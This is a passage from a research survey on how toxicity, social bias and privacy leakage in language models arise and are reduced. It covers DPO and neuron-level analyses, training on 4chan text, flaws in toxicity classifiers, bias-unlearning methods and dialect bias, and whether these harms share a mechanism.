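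Patching all four groups reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The figure could exceed 100% because the patch left out neurons whose toxic contribution had risen. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since Yang and colleagues chose the neurons because their toxic contribution had fallen. The failure of the 256 toxic neurons is more informative, but they were chosen for their direction, not for how much they changed, so another small set might still account for a large share of the reduction. The effects are also not additive. In Mistral-7B, patching the 256 lowered the toxicity score to 0.455, but patching the whole group that pointed towards toxicity and had positive activations, about 70,000 neurons, lowered it only to 0.502.

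A separate experiment better supports the idea that small, widespread changes are enough. Without using the trained model, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, lowering those that point towards toxicity and raising those that point away from it. This matched or beat DPO on all four models, but it made their continuations of Wikipedia sentences somewhat less like the real ones.

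The two studies disagree about which neurons matter. Both found that DPO affects when the model writes abuse but leaves its ability to do so largely intact. Neither tested unlearning or task vectors, so other methods that change the weights may work differently.

### Training on toxic text can make detoxification easier

A model needs some knowledge of abuse to moderate a forum or translate a threat accurately. Several of the classifiers developers now use to catch toxic text are themselves language models. Deleting all toxic text from the training data could therefore be a mistake, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that it can even make a model harder to detoxify.

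Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. A rare concept may have to share its direction with common ones, and subtracting that direction would then disturb them too. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, they found that a rare feature overlapped less with the others as they added more examples of it.

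They tested the idea on Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same clean web text, C4, plus some posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points, and they trained two models at each step. Models with more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity. Probes on their attention heads were also about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more heads had very accurate probes.

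Li and colleagues then steered 30 of the most accurate heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They also tried DPO and a prompt asking for respectful language. The table compares the clean model with the 10% version, which did best under steering. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and the loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Repair | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
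|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without a repair, the model trained on 4chan is more toxic than the clean model. With any of the repairs, it is less toxic than the clean model given the same repair. But steering at the same strength damages the two models by different amounts, so it is fairer to compare settings with a similar loss. The 4chan model with medium steering has about the same loss as the clean model with strong steering (2.85 against 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on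 RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

The DPO result is more convincing, because toxicity is much lower on both tests at almost the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning gained only about two points from the added 4chan text. The researchers also attacked the models with 200 adversarial prompts. Under strong steering, 38.5% of the attacks succeeded on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

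These are small models trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the best share of 4chan data for their own models. 4chan posts are informal and argumentative as well as abusive, so a comparison with harmless forum posts would help show whether the toxicity itself made the difference.

A developer could also keep toxic text but label it. In one method they tested, Li and colleagues labeled each training text as toxic or non-toxic, then prompted the finished model to continue a non-toxic post. This lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0 but barely changed the RealToxicityPrompts score.

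No similar argument applies to Peter W.'s phone number. Extra copies in the training data would only strengthen the memorisation, and a model doesn't need to have memorised his number to recognise phone numbers or keep them private.

### What a toxicity score measures

Nearly all these results come from automatic classifiers. Suppose a share p of a model's outputs is really toxic, and a classifier catches a share s of those but also wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. The measured rate is

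measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If 1% of a model's outputs are toxic (p), and a classifier catches 80% of those (s) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (f), the measured rate is 1.79%, and more than half of the flagged outputs are harmless. A fix that halves the real rate lowers the measured rate to about 1.4%. A fix that makes the model express the same contempt more politely, so that the classifier catches only 20% of it, lowers the measured rate further, to 1.19%, even though the real rate is still 1%.

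The Perspective API, which several of these studies use, comes from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. They report that the API misses implied hatred and flags reclaimed slurs and African-American English too often. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

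Perspective has also changed over time without clear notice. When researchers rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A model could therefore seem to improve between two papers because the classifier had become more lenient. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to reproduce its scores. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed record.

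The problem they call circular evaluation affects the DPO studies too. Both sets of probes were trained on comments that Jigsaw released. The first study's probe helped generate the toxic half of the DPO training pairs, and the second study reused those pairs. Lee and colleagues then scored the results with Perspective, and Yang and colleagues with Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw data. The direction, the training pairs and the scores therefore reflect much the same idea of toxicity, and any blind spot in it could go unnoticed at every stage.

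That idea gives a lot of weight to swearing. According to its documentation, Detoxify treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Yang and colleagues also built a toxicity direction without a probe, by subtracting the average of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "peace", from the average of five swear words. Using this direction for the 1% edit lowered toxicity scores by 36–53%. The edit clearly makes models swear less, but the lower scores are weaker evidence that it stops them from calmly demeaning people.

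A model's baseline toxicity score depends on the classifier. On the same 1,199 prompts, unmodified GPT-2 Medium scored 0.453 with Perspective and 0.545 with Detoxify, though differences in how the two teams generated text may explain part of the gap. The score fell after DPO by 54% on one classifier and 61% on the other, so in this case both support the broad conclusion that DPO reduces toxicity. Newer guard models let developers write their own definition of toxicity in the prompt. This makes the definition explicit, but two developers' results may then measure different things.

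### How toxic recent models are

Current models rarely write abuse in response to ordinary prompts, but some do so often when researchers try to provoke it.

| Model | Prompts | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | A sample from RealToxicityPrompts | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Ordinary prompts from RealToxicityPrompts | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Its "challenge" prompts | 36.5% |
| Three Llama 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B, all instruction-tuned | Stress test from ToxiGen | 34–40% |

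The OLMo figure comes from *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), the two Llama-3-8B-Instruct figures from *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025), and the last row from *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026). The tests used different classifiers and settings, so only the broad contrast is reliable. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* reports the same pattern, with mostly harmless replies to harmless prompts.

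These are small open models. OpenAI tests its larger ones on difficult conversations taken from real use, because its older tests had become too easy, and publishes how often they respond safely. It reports that GPT-5.5 responded safely in 82% of the harassment cases, compared with 71% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the company's safety evaluations. It also warns that error rates on these conversations don't represent average use. A failure can mean that the model wrote something hateful at a user's request, which is a different problem from insulting a user without provocation.

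These scores also depend on the grader. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.5 Instant handled 82.7% of the hate cases safely. In a later update, it reported 100% for the same model and warned that changes in graders, datasets and policies make scores from different reports hard to compare.

Unlearning can further reduce toxicity in a model that has already had preference training. Xie and colleagues prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to produce toxic text, subtracted a task vector trained on that text, then used ordinary text to repair the damage from the subtraction. The toxic share on challenge prompts fell from 36.5% to 4.8%, while perplexity rose only from 7.2 to 7.6. Further DPO training left the share at 36.5%. Subtracting a task vector trained on toxic text the model had not written cut the share to 8.7% but raised perplexity to 10.4. All the challenge results are multiples of 1/104, which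 suggests a test of 104 prompts. If so, the two subtraction methods differ by only four prompts.

### Does it matter that the ability remains?

An obvious objection to suppressing toxicity is that it doesn't solve the problem, because the behaviour can come back. Lee and colleagues restored it with a small adjustment, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that later fine-tuning can unintentionally undo much of a model's safety training. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that a small disruption anywhere in the network might expose them.

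The objection to suppression is strong for personal data. If an address is still in the weights, one successful prompt is enough to expose it, and the person can't make it secret again. An insult, however, does its harm when somebody reads it. Information about insults in a model's weights harms nobody if the model never directs them at anyone, and it also helps the model recognise abuse. If the aim is to protect users, it is reasonable to measure the rate of abuse in actual use, and suppression can solve the problem.

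This reply is weaker for models whose weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune them and the developer can't monitor or correct every copy. Removing the ability to produce toxic language would offer more protection in that case, at least against accidents. It would do less against people who want to produce abuse, since they could retrain the model on abusive text, which is easy to find.

The more practical worry is that a company may fine-tune a model on its own harmless documents and weaken the suppression without noticing. Its customers would then receive unprompted abuse. The company can guard against this by repeating the toxicity tests after every change to the model. A few thousand random samples of ordinary use would be enough to detect a noticeable rise in the rate of toxic output.

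## Social bias: where it comes from and what reduces it

Unlike a memorized phone number, a bias may come from the corpus as a whole rather than from particular documents. For example, a training corpus might contain 1,000 polite, accurate sentences about nurses, of which 900 call the nurse "she" and 100 "he". A model that fits this corpus will write "she" in 90% of its own sentences about nurses.

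| Change to the corpus | Sentences with "she" | Sentences with "he" | Share with "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Delete one "she" sentence | 899 | 100 | 89.99% |
| Delete all 900 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Delete 800 of them | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Add 800 "he" sentences | 900 | 900 | 50% |

Suppose a corpus has 900 sentences that call a nurse "she" and 100 that say "he". If the forget set contains all 900 sentences with "she", the bias reverses and the model calls every nurse "he". Deleting 800 of them balances the corpus, and any 800 will do because the sentences with "she" are interchangeable. Deleting just one changes almost nothing, so no single sentence causes the bias. Adding 800 sentences with "he" also balances the corpus and keeps all the information about nursing in the originals, but someone has to write the new sentences.

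Someone has to choose how often a model should call a nurse "she", because the corpus doesn't determine the right rate. The choice depends on what the model is for. If 90% of nurses are women, a model that writes "she" 90% of the time describes the profession accurately. A school might still prefer 50%, so that its teaching materials don't suggest nursing is unsuitable for boys. A developer might want the model to write "they" whenever the nurse's sex is unknown.

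Real training data also include more writing from some groups than from others. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that African American Language, a dialect of English, makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training sets. One reason is that the filters developers use to clean web text remove a disproportionate amount of writing in this dialect.

### Definitions of fairness can conflict

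Choosing a target is harder when a model makes decisions about people. Suppose a landlord uses a model to screen 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 would pay their rent reliably, and in group B, 20 would. These shares are the groups' base rates. The model approves 80% of the reliable applicants and 20% of the unreliable ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
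| Reliable applicants approved | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unreliable applicants approved | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Total approved | 50 | 32 |
| Share of approved applicants who are reliable | 80% | 50% |

The model is fair in the sense that it makes errors at the same rate in both groups. But it approves far more people from group A, and its approval is a much better sign of reliability there. If p is the base rate, t the approval rate for reliable applicants and f the approval rate for unreliable ones, then

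share of approved applicants who are reliable = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

If a model approves the same nonzero fraction of reliable applicants in both groups, and the same nonzero fraction of unreliable ones, the share of approved applicants who are reliable will be higher in the group with more reliable applicants. This share can be equal only if the groups' base rates are equal. To raise it to 80% in group B while approving 16 reliable applicants, the model could approve only 4 of the 80 unreliable ones. An unreliable applicant would then have a 5% chance of approval in group B and a 20% chance in group A. To raise group B's total approvals from 32 to 50, matching group A, the landlord would have to approve 18 more people, at least 14 of them unreliable.

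A perfect model would make no errors in either group but would still approve 50 people from one and 20 from the other. Whether that is fair depends partly on why the base rates differ, since past discrimination may have left one group with less money for rent. The reference letter example avoids this conflict because it compares equally good students, so the base rates are equal by design.

### Unlearning a stereotype without reversing it

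Most methods for reducing bias in language models settle the question of the target by aiming for a stereotype score of 50. Liu and colleagues published one such method, BiasUnlearn, in September 2025. They designed it to avoid the problem in the nurse corpus, where removing the stereotype reverses it. The method trains a small LoRA correction on sentences from StereoSet, and has five parts:

1. *Forgetting.* The method lowers the probability of stereotyped sentences, using a loss called negative preference optimization (NPO).
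2. *Retention.* It trains normally on the anti-stereotyped versions of those sentences. Each step uses 28 sentences from the retain set and 4 from the forget set.
3. *Stability.* On unrelated sentences, it penalises any change from the original model's predictions.
4. *A mixed forget set.* It adds a small number of anti-stereotyped sentences to the forget set.
5. *Swapping.* If the stereotype score for one kind of bias falls below 50 during training, the two sets for that kind of bias trade places.

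The NPO loss for one sentence is

loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r)

where r is the sentence's current probability divided by its original probability. The strength of the push against the sentence is proportional to 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, the push has its full strength at the start, two thirds of it when the probability has halved, and 18% when the probability has fallen to a tenth. Gradient ascent has no such brake.

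The brake doesn't stop the model from going past forgetting the stereotype to learning its opposite, because both push the model in the same direction. The mixed forget set weakens that push, and swapping reverses it. The same sentence can therefore need to be forgotten at one point in training and retained at another. Likewise, a sentence with "she" in the nurse corpus is surplus only while the corpus has too many such sentences.

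The control is rough, however, because Liu and colleagues decide when to swap and when to stop by testing the model on 50 examples of each kind of bias. A perfectly balanced model could easily score anywhere between 36 and 64 on a sample that small.

The method was also tested on GPT-2 Large with its parts removed one at a time. Without the retention loss, the stereotype score after 1,000 steps was 47.6, close to the ideal of 50, but the language modelling score (LMS) was only 57.7, compared with 93.0 for the full method. A badly damaged model can have a stereotype score near 50 because it is choosing almost at random.

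The main results compare BiasUnlearn with the weight-editing method BiasEdit.

| Model | Original stereotype score | BiasUnlearn | Loss in LMS | BiasEdit | Loss in LMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.74 | 50.83 | 0.20 | 53.87 | 2.63 |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.26 | 50.62 | 0.26 | 54.19 | 3.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.19 | 49.92 | 0.40 | 45.93 | 26.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 67.69 | 51.71 | 1.42 | 45.20 | 13.56 |

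Liu and colleagues list losses of 0.4 and 26.07 for Llama3-8B, but those figures appear to belong to Mistral-7B. They report an ICAT of 72.79 for BiasEdit on Llama3-8B. With a stereotype score of 45.2, that requires an LMS of 72.79 × 50/45.2 = 80.5, which is 13.6 points below the original 94.1. The table here therefore swaps the two models' losses.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, BiasUnlearn closed about 90% of the distance between Llama3-8B's stereotype score and 50, while BiasEdit overshot, and the edited model preferred the anti-stereotyped sentence in 54.8% of pairs. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports no such reversal on this model, with scores of 49.2 for gender, 53.5 for race and 51.1 for religion. It does not report on stereotypes about professions, where Liu and colleagues found the largest overshoot (40.3). The two papers agree more closely on the damage to the model,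 as Xu and colleagues also found that the LMS fell by 10 to 13 points.

Liu and colleagues also tried two standard fine-tuning methods on Llama3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences rarely took the score below 50. DPO kept lowering it, so a developer would have to stop training at the right moment. The difference makes sense, because supervised training teaches the model to match the proportions in its data, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected sentences widens.

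### Does the balance carry over to other text?

BiasUnlearn trains and tests on different parts of StereoSet. The sentences differ, but they share a format and a way of expressing stereotypes, so a good score may partly come from fitting to StereoSet. Ethos had a harder test because it had to generalise from one benchmark to another.

As a check, Liu and colleagues tested BiasUnlearn on CrowS-Pairs. Llama3-8B's scores fell from 60.3 to 49.6 for gender, from 59.1 to 50.3 for race and from 74.3 to 52.4 for religion. But they used a different saved version of each model for this test because, they said, the two benchmarks have different distributions. The results show that the method can balance a model on either benchmark, but they don't show that any single model was balanced on both.

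Tests on generated text are more informative than tests that compare the probabilities a model assigns to pairs of sentences, because users see only the text. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether text from Llama3-8B-Instruct was biased.

| Share of outputs judged biased | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a text, before | 50% | 42% | 52% |
| Continuing a text, after | 25% | 26% | 30% |
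| Conversation, before | 22% | 21% | 31% |
| Conversation, after | 21% | 13% | 26% |

The improvement is real but much smaller than the stereotype score suggests. The score fell from 66.0 to 48.4, slightly past perfect balance, yet GPT-4 still found bias in at least a quarter of the continuations. A model can give two supplied sentences balanced probabilities and still write biased text of its own.

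Liu and colleagues also conclude that the edited model can still recognise bias. The evidence for this is weak, because the original model showed little ability to recognise bias before the edit. It scored only 0.50 on a yes-or-no test, about what guessing would achieve.

Liu and colleagues trained the correction on the base version of Llama3-8B, then added it to the instruction-tuned version without further training. That version's stereotype score fell from 66.0 to 50.8, while its LMS fell by only 1.2 points. The base version had scored 67.7 before the correction, so instruction tuning had barely changed this kind of bias. The researchers infer that bias forms during pretraining and that ordinary fine-tuning leaves it in place. That fits the nurse corpus, where the model learns the association by predicting the next word well.

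### Reducing one kind of bias can increase another

Many methods target one kind of bias at a time. Chand and colleagues (November 2025) tested whether targeting one kind affects the others. They applied four methods to ten models, targeting gender, race, religion and profession in turn, for a total of 160 runs. After each run, they measured all four kinds with StereoSet.

| Method | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
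|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |
| An instruction in the prompt | 45.0% |
| Removing a bias direction from the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Removing it from one layer | 35.0% |

An edit that moved the score up or down at random would lower it about half the time, and three of the four methods lowered it less often than that. Even BiasEdit's figure overstates its success, because it includes any fall in the score, even one that takes it further below 50.

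Chand and colleagues report their main results using ICAT, a score that combines bias and coherence. ICAT for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of runs, while 31.5% of the measurements on other kinds of bias got significantly worse. Edits aimed at race lowered the average ICAT for race by 1.7 points and for profession by 3.2. Because a loss of coherence also lowers ICAT, these drops don't prove that bias increased. But Chand and colleagues also plotted the stereotype scores separately, and in many runs the targeted score fell while another rose.

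Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations. Chand and colleagues give two possible explanations. One is that texts about religion often mention ethnicity, gender roles or particular jobs, so an edit to any of these also affects religion. The other is that the test has only 78 items about religion, so a change in four of them moves the score by five points.

Some spillover is almost inevitable when the categories overlap. An edit that weakens the link between "nurse" and "she" changes what the model has learned about both a gender and a profession. BiasUnlearn deals with this by training on all four kinds of bias together and correcting any whose score falls below 50, but it can correct only the kinds it measures. Liu and colleagues report results for three of the nine categories in CrowS-Pairs.

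### Forgetting the wrong thing

An edit may also remove something other than its intended target. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in image classifiers in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has photographs of water birds and land birds. The background matches the bird in 99.5% of the training images, so a model can do well by recognising water instead of the bird. They then used gradient ascent and other methods to make the model forget one of the two classes.

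Images with the usual background were easy for the model to learn but hard to remove from it. After gradient ascent, the model still recognised 23.5% of the forgotten class on a test set with equal numbers of usual and unusual backgrounds. This figure averages 45.2% for one type of background and about 1.8% for the other. A model retrained without the class would score zero on both. Kwon and colleagues' method, which treats easy and hard images separately, lowered the two scores to about 12% and zero.

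Kwon and colleagues call the problem "shortcut unlearning" because they think the model forgets the background cue instead of the bird. During unlearning, its performance on images with unusual backgrounds improved for a time, as if it had stopped relying on the background. A simple classifier also became worse at detecting the background from the model's internal representations. This evidence comes from charts, and the final numbers don't fit it well. In the training images, the model still recognised the group with the usual background but not the other group, whereas a model that had lost the background cue should treat both alike. The results clearly show that forgetting was uneven, but they are weaker evidence that the model lost the cue.

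This result may not apply directly to language models. The classifier had to forget a labelled class, while a language model has no label for "stereotype". The researchers also built the 99.5% correlation into the data, and few associations in ordinary text are that strong. But a similar mistake is possible with text. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn "The nurse said that she was tired". The model could make "she" rarer everywhere, do the same to "nurse", or weaken the link between them. All three raise the loss on the forget set, but only weakening the link reduces the bias. The developer could check for the other two by measuring how often the model writes "she" after "The woman said that" and how often it mentions nurses.

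### Bias that ordinary tests miss

A successful edit may leave the bias in another form. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed this with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and give related words similar lists. An earlier method had removed the gender direction, the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she", from every word that should be neutral. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to female words than to male ones.

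Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings and had a program sort their edited versions into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier they trained on 1,000 edited words identified the original gender bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before the edit.

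This happens because the edit changes each word's position relative to "he" and "she" but hardly moves it relative to other words. "Nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so a program that sorts job applications could still treat these words as a group and penalise them together. Current language models compute a new representation of a word for each context, so the percentages don't apply to them. But two of the methods that Chand and colleagues tested remove a direction in much the same way, so the same objection applies to those methods.

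Bias can also go undetected in tests that name a group. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gave 12 models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked them to judge the speaker. In one pair, the texts begin "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard American English. When told that the speaker had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for the first group and 22.8% for the second.

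Hofmann and colleagues found that models gave much more positive answers when asked about African Americans by name than when responding to text in African American English. They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, and rated the models' strongest stereotypes from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 for questions that named the group, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for dialect, a change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers point out that common feedback datasets have no examples that teach a model to treat African American English and Standard American English equally.

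Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English. The models had to describe the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective, the researchers calculated

q = log Pr(adjective | dialect) − log Pr(adjective | standard American English)

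with an adjustment for the adjective's length. A q of 0.18 means that the adjective is about 20% more probable for the dialect, because e^0.18 is 1.20. For negative adjectives, the average was 0.154 for African American English and 0.123 for Nigerian Pidgin. It was −0.167 for standard Nigerian English, so the models described its speakers less negatively than speakers of standard American English.

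These effects are small. Abdullah and Orji repeated the test with meaningless differences, such as whether a person likes red or blue, and the dialect effects were only modestly larger. Some results don't look like stereotypes. In the roommate test, Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable, by nearly the same amount. The consistency across models is stronger evidence than the averages. For African American English, negative adjectives became more probable in all ten models in the roommate test, and in nine of ten in the neighbour test.

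The models also predict text in the two penalised varieties less accurately. Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92 between a variety's perplexity and the negativity of its adjectives, and suggest that a shortage of training text contributes to the bias. But the correlation comes from just four varieties, so it could be a coincidence.

The form of the question also affects how much bias a model shows. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate versions of tweets in two dialects from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects was generally larger when a model saw both versions together than when it rated each alone, though not for every Llama model tested. An employer who asks a model to rank candidates may therefore get more biased results than one who asks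 for separate scores.

Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the same rating, using each model's own rating of the standard English version as the target. This reduced the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but did not consistently do so in side-by-side comparisons. They also had to choose a target, and their choice assumes that the standard English rating is right.

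### How recent models score

Psychologists measure people's unstated associations with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly they sort words into pairs of categories. Bai and colleagues adapted it for language models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). Their version gives a model a shuffled list of words about careers and families, for example, and asks it to put either "Ben" or "Julia" next to each one. The score is

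score = (share of career words given to Ben) + (share of family words given to Julia) − 1

A score of 1 means every choice follows the stereotype, 0 means no overall preference, and −1 means every choice goes against it. According to *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), scores on this test also predict models' decisions.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the test on 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They compared models that answered immediately with models that first worked through the task in writing.

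| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

A model would get Claude's score of 0.589 by following the stereotype for about 79% of the words in each category. With reasoning, the equivalent is 59%. The OpenAI comparison is less clear because it involves two different models. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers' newer models may score differently.

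Reasoning did the most to weaken stereotypes that people widely recognise as harmful, such as the link between race and guilt. It made almost no difference to associations with skin tone or weight, perhaps because "dark" and "fat" also have everyday meanings unrelated to people. It also did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as those between neutral words and good or bad things. The word "cause", for example, is neutral but often appears near words like "damage".

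This pattern suggests that the models learned to recognise certain stereotypes and avoid acting on them, but kept the associations. If so, reasoning suppresses the bias without removing it. The same model can then pass or fail a bias test depending on a setting, so a company should test it with the setting its customers will use.

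## Whether the three harms share a mechanism

A model that keeps a stereotyped association but avoids acting on it has one mechanism that holds the association and another that affects what it writes. The claim that bias, toxicity and privacy leakage share a mechanism can therefore mean several things:

- *A common cause:* the same feature of training produces all three.
- *A common representation:* the same weights, or the same directions in the activations, carry all three.
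- *A common control:* the same part of the model determines whether it goes along with a sensitive request.

If the harms had a common cause, changing the training data to reduce one would reduce the others. If they had a common representation, one edit to the trained model might remove them all. If they had a common control, a developer could make the model decline all the relevant requests at once, but the model would keep whatever it had learned.

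### A common cause

All three harms come from fitting the training text, but so do grammar and arithmetic, so this explains little. A more useful comparison is what would have to change in the text to prevent each harm. Preventing the nurse stereotype would require changing the proportion of sentences about nurses that use "she". Preventing the leak of Peter W.'s phone number would require changing six web pages. Preventing an insult would mainly require changing the situations in which people use it in the text.

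Perhaps these cases differ only in how many records carry the pattern, from a few pages to millions of sentences. Some evidence does suggest that the distinction between them is not sharp. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* describes 177 email addresses that models memorized with help from other text. The researchers removed text containing the same names from the latest batch of training data and retrained the models on the rest. The retrained models still memorized only 10 of the addresses, so memorization of even a single address can depend on text outside the record that contains it.

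Toxicity depends on many interchangeable training records. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) describes a Llama model that became toxic after fine-tuning on online comments. When the researchers made it unlearn a random selection of the data, its output was still repetitive, incoherent or mildly toxic. This may be because the remaining comments carried the same pattern, but the evidence is only a few sample outputs.

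But the number of records isn't the only difference, because each kind of target can occur in few records or in many:

| What the developer wants | Few records | Many records |
|---|---|---|
| The model never reproduces it | A phone number on six pages | An access key on a thousand pages |
| The model uses it only in suitable contexts | A rare slur | A common swear word |
| The model uses it at a chosen rate | "He" in three sentences about a rare trade | "She" in a million sentences about nurses |

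The number of records affects how easily a developer can find them all, but the harms also differ in whether deleting those records fixes the problem. Deleting every copy of the access key gives the right result. Deleting all three sentences about the rare trade doesn't make the model neutral, because it will probably generalize from text about similar trades.

Bias and toxicity still share a source, because people often insult others by repeating stereotypes. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested whether toxic text makes models more biased. They trained small models similar to BERT, an older Google model, on about 100 million words. Classifiers had flagged 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences clearly reduced bias, measured as the average score on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed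 language ability as much but reduced bias less.

They also had a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning. This reduced bias surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have added biases of its own. Another possibility is that the bias came from the sentences' claims, which the rewriting preserved, rather than from their rudeness.

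Toxic text can't be the only cause of bias, however. In another experiment, they left the toxic sentences in and added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word. This also reduced bias, and much more than duplicating random sentences did. They measured only bias and language ability, so their results don't show whether balancing the genders makes a model less toxic.

### Unlearning one bias can reduce others

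To look for a common representation, researchers can remove one harm from a finished model and measure another. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transfer Unlearning*, did this with hate speech about women. GPT-4 picked out the harmful word in each sentence, such as "backbones" in "Women have no backbones". The researchers then trained GPT-2 to lower

log Pr(harmful word | the words before it)

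This method applies gradient ascent to one word instead of the whole sentence. It took 50 steps with eight examples each, and perplexity rose only from 29.9 to 30.7. The researchers then measured three kinds of bias. The last column of the table converts their percentages into the net number of test items that changed.

| Bias | Test | Before | After | Gap to 50 closed | Net change in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
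| Gender | CrowS-Pairs | 58.40 | 56.11 | 27% | 6 of 262 |
| Gender | StereoSet | 63.14 | 61.18 | 15% | 5 of 255 |
| Race | CrowS-Pairs | 57.75 | 55.04 | 35% | 14 of 516 |
| Race | StereoSet | 59.98 | 57.38 | 26% | 25 of 962 |
| Religion | CrowS-Pairs | 67.62 | 63.81 | 22% | 4 of 105 |
| Religion | StereoSet | 56.96 | 53.16 | 55% | 3 of 79 |

All six scores moved towards 50, although the forget set was only about women. The religion results rest on three or four items, so the race results are more reliable. The race scores improved more than the gender scores on both tests. If the method had weakened only the link between women and particular insults, gender should have improved most.

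General damage to the model could also move every score towards 50, but it is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Damage alone would close 26% of the gap only if the model chose at random in about a quarter of the items. That would lower its language modelling score by at least six points, but the score fell by 1.35.

Lu and colleagues suggest that "women" and "Black" have similar representations because both words often appear in text about discrimination, so changing one representation also affects the other, but they did not test this. Making the model unlearn harmless sentences about women would help show whether the hateful content mattered.

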